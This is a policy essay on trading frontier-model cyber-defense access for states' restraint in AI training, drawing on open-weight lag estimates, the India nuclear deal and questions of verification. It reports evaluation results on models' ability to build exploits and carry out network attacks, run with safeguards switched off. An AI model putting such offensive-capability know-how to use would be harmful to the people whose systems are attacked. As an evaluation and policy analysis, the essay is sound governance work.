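Most states would give up little by accepting such an offer. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. A promise of restraint from a country with no AI developer and few chips would change almost nothing now, although it might matter later if training became much cheaper.

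A state that could compete in frontier AI would give up far more by agreeing to restraint. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies are pursuing frontier AI. These governments hope for economic growth, military uses and independence from American suppliers. Help with finding software flaws would provide only a small part of that, so it could be one item in a larger package but would not be enough on its own.

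### How long the value lasts

A state would not need to bargain for access to a model if it could soon download a comparable one for free. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, based on two leading Chinese models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 did as well as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released, so the range understates its lag on that test.

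The open models were also cheaper. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The forecast covers closed models as well as open ones, so it measures something different from AISI's gap. Both suggest that a particular model stays unusually capable for a year at most.

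Suppose a state promises not to train frontier models for five years and gets access to one model in return. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, the state has an advantage for 7% to 12% of the period. Under Anthropic's forecast, the share is 10% to 20%. The state would then have at least four years of restraint left with no further advantage from the model. Flaws that its agency found and the maker patched during the head start would stay patched, but five years is a long commitment for an advantage that lasts a year at most.

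Under a renewed offer, by contrast, the state would get each new model as long as it kept its promise, and would stay about six months ahead of anything it could download. If it started a frontier project and lost access, that advantage would disappear within about six months. The short lead therefore helps the supplier, which would never have to reward years of good behavior in advance, because the state can't collect one model, break its promise and keep a lasting advantage.

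But the same short lead limits the punishment for breaking the promise, because a state that loses access falls back only about six months, to the best open-weight model. That could still matter, since a later test suggests that models can improve a great deal in six months. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to measure how far it could get toward a full exploit.

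| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the V8 flaws | 32% | 76.2% |
| V8 flaws on which the model ran its own code, the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The 76.2% average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the public versions would have done worse. AISI had also warned that it could not predict from its four-to-seven-month estimate whether open models would improve as suddenly as closed models did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For the hardest work, renewed access may therefore be worth more than the gap in months suggests.

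If a government waited as long for access as ENISA did for Mythos 5, it would lose half of a six-month advantage, and slow patching by IT providers could use up the rest.

### Whether a state could believe the promise

After the US government lifted its June 2026 order against foreign users of two Anthropic models, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department could still pull back access. If it did, a state that had given up its own AI program in return for a model would be much worse off than ENISA was, because it would have no alternative left.

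The supplier can also reverse its concession faster than the recipient can. It can end hosted access in an afternoon, while a state that has disbanded a frontier project needs years to rehire the researchers and build the data centers. Dennis and colleagues warn that recipients who plan around a benefit may be more vulnerable after losing it than if they had never received it.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China invested in theirs, because none of them trusted that they would always be able to use GPS.

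Some Europeans have already drawn the same conclusion about AI. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) cite the June interruption as a reason for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. A partnership could guarantee its members access to its own models and a say in how safely they are trained. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has roughly a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power. Still, the interruption made them want more frontier development, while the exchange is supposed to reduce it.

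Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee from a developer would be weak, since its home government can overrule it. A treaty or statute could do more, for example by requiring six months' notice before a withdrawal and letting the recipient state keep the models it already uses. Having several suppliers would help if they were not all American. The state could keep its restraint reversible at first by suspending large training runs while keeping its researchers and chips.

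The most believable offer would be to hand over the model's weights, because nobody could then switch the model off from abroad. But the supplier would lose the oversight that hosting gives it, and no contract can entirely remove that conflict.

### What India separated

The civil nuclear agreement between the United States and India is a useful but inexact analogy. India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the NPT, so most suppliers refused to sell it reactors and fuel. President Bush promised to seek changes to American law and an exception to international export guidelines. In return, India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civil ones.

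India's 2006 separation plan would place eight more power reactors under inspection, for a total of 14 out of 22, along with several plants that made or stored fuel (Congressional Research Service, 2006). In an earlier version of its report, the Congressional Research Service (2006) put the 14 reactors at about 65% of India's nuclear energy output. It also warned that the plan's credibility depended on the types of facility covered as well as their number, because some pose a greater risk of contributing to weapons.

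India decided when to offer each nuclear facility. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) explained that its weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". A cyber agency whose defenders and attackers work in the same building has much the same problem, because the two groups also share a history and often the same skills.

The separation of civil and military facilities still gave inspectors something definite to check. The IAEA's agreement with India, which took effect in May 2009, lists the facilities under safeguards in an annex, and BIS notes that the IAEA updates the list regularly. Inspectors can visit a listed reactor and measure the fuel that goes in and comes out. But the Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* found that the plan had produced three groups of facilities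 rather than two: civil ones under safeguards, civil ones outside them, and military ones. The overlap between the groups is not transparent.

A state could make a similar list of a civil cyber unit's staff, machines and accounts, and an inspector could check it. She could not check whether the unit had reported every flaw it found, because she would have no expected total to compare with the report. Nuclear inspectors can calculate roughly how much plutonium a reactor should produce from a given amount of fuel, so they can notice a shortfall. But nobody knows how many flaws a router contains, so if the unit reports six, the inspector can't tell whether it found six or nine.

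Critics of the India deal also argued that imported fuel for civil reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. Access to an AI model could have a similar effect even if no software flaws were shared. If the model took over work that ten defenders had been doing, the agency could move five of them to its offensive unit.

Inspectors could verify that a state was not training a frontier model far more reliably than they could verify that it used its access only for defense. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for much as they look for reactors.

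### Which states the offer would reward

India kept its nuclear weapons and gained civil nuclear trade that other countries had given up weapons to get. Other governments might conclude that they would do better to build first and negotiate later. Offering cyber defense only to states with frontier AI projects would create the same incentive. Governments could start a project mainly to trade it away, and countries that had never tried to build one would get no offer.

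The supplier could avoid this by offering the same help to every state that accepts the limits, whatever its abilities. That would cost more, and many of the promises would change nothing, but no state would gain by starting a project. Poor countries would still benefit less. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that many defenders lack the resources and expertise to use AI for cyber defense.

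A promise to limit frontier training is also no evidence that a government won't misuse the model for hacking. It could keep the promise and still use the model to find flaws for its spies or to break into its political opponents' phones. The states that can offer the most restraint are often rich countries with capable intelligence services, so a supplier might give the model to those most able to misuse it. The supplier would still need to vet each agency, and could give a doubtful one results from a security vendor instead of an account.

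Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing technology can narrow the gap between leading and lagging states and so encourage those behind to race. Hosted access to a cyber model carries less of this risk than sharing chips or weights would, but some risk remains because a state could use the model's answers to help train its own model.

### The case for help without conditions

Some defensive help arguably should not depend on whether a government agrees to restrain its AI development. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread to more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, and a second global attack followed within weeks. Chatham House uses these cases to argue that interdependent networks can turn a small attack into a large one. If a country loses its defensive help because its government wants its own AI models, criminals can use its unpatched machines to attack everyone else. The loss would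 also harm the country's hospitals and their patients, who didn't make the decision.

A supplier that withdraws help from a state also leaves its own citizens more exposed. The state knows this and may doubt that the supplier would keep withholding help during a serious attack, which undermines the threat behind the exchange.

Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent from space, where the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China, to prevent collisions. The closest cyber equivalents are patches, warnings about attacks and advice on temporary protection. A cyber-permissive model is a poor equivalent because it can build exploits as well as find flaws. The argument about shared danger supports giving every state patches, warnings and advice, but it is much weaker for a model that some states would use to attack their neighbors.

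Conditions on access also favor countries that already have power. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that companies and governments develop and distribute AI within existing imbalances between countries. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restricting access to Mythos concentrates control over AI. A state with no chips, minerals or frontier project has little to bargain with, yet its networks may be among the easiest to break into.

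The argument against free help is that it gives away leverage that could reduce a greater danger. If Scher and colleagues are right about extinction, getting even a few more states to accept limits might be worth some additional cyberattacks. But the offer of cyber defense would have to persuade those states, and they can already get much of it through public patches and open-weight models. Chips are a stronger inducement because a state can't download them. Negotiators could make chips conditional on restraint and leave basic defensive help out of the bargain.
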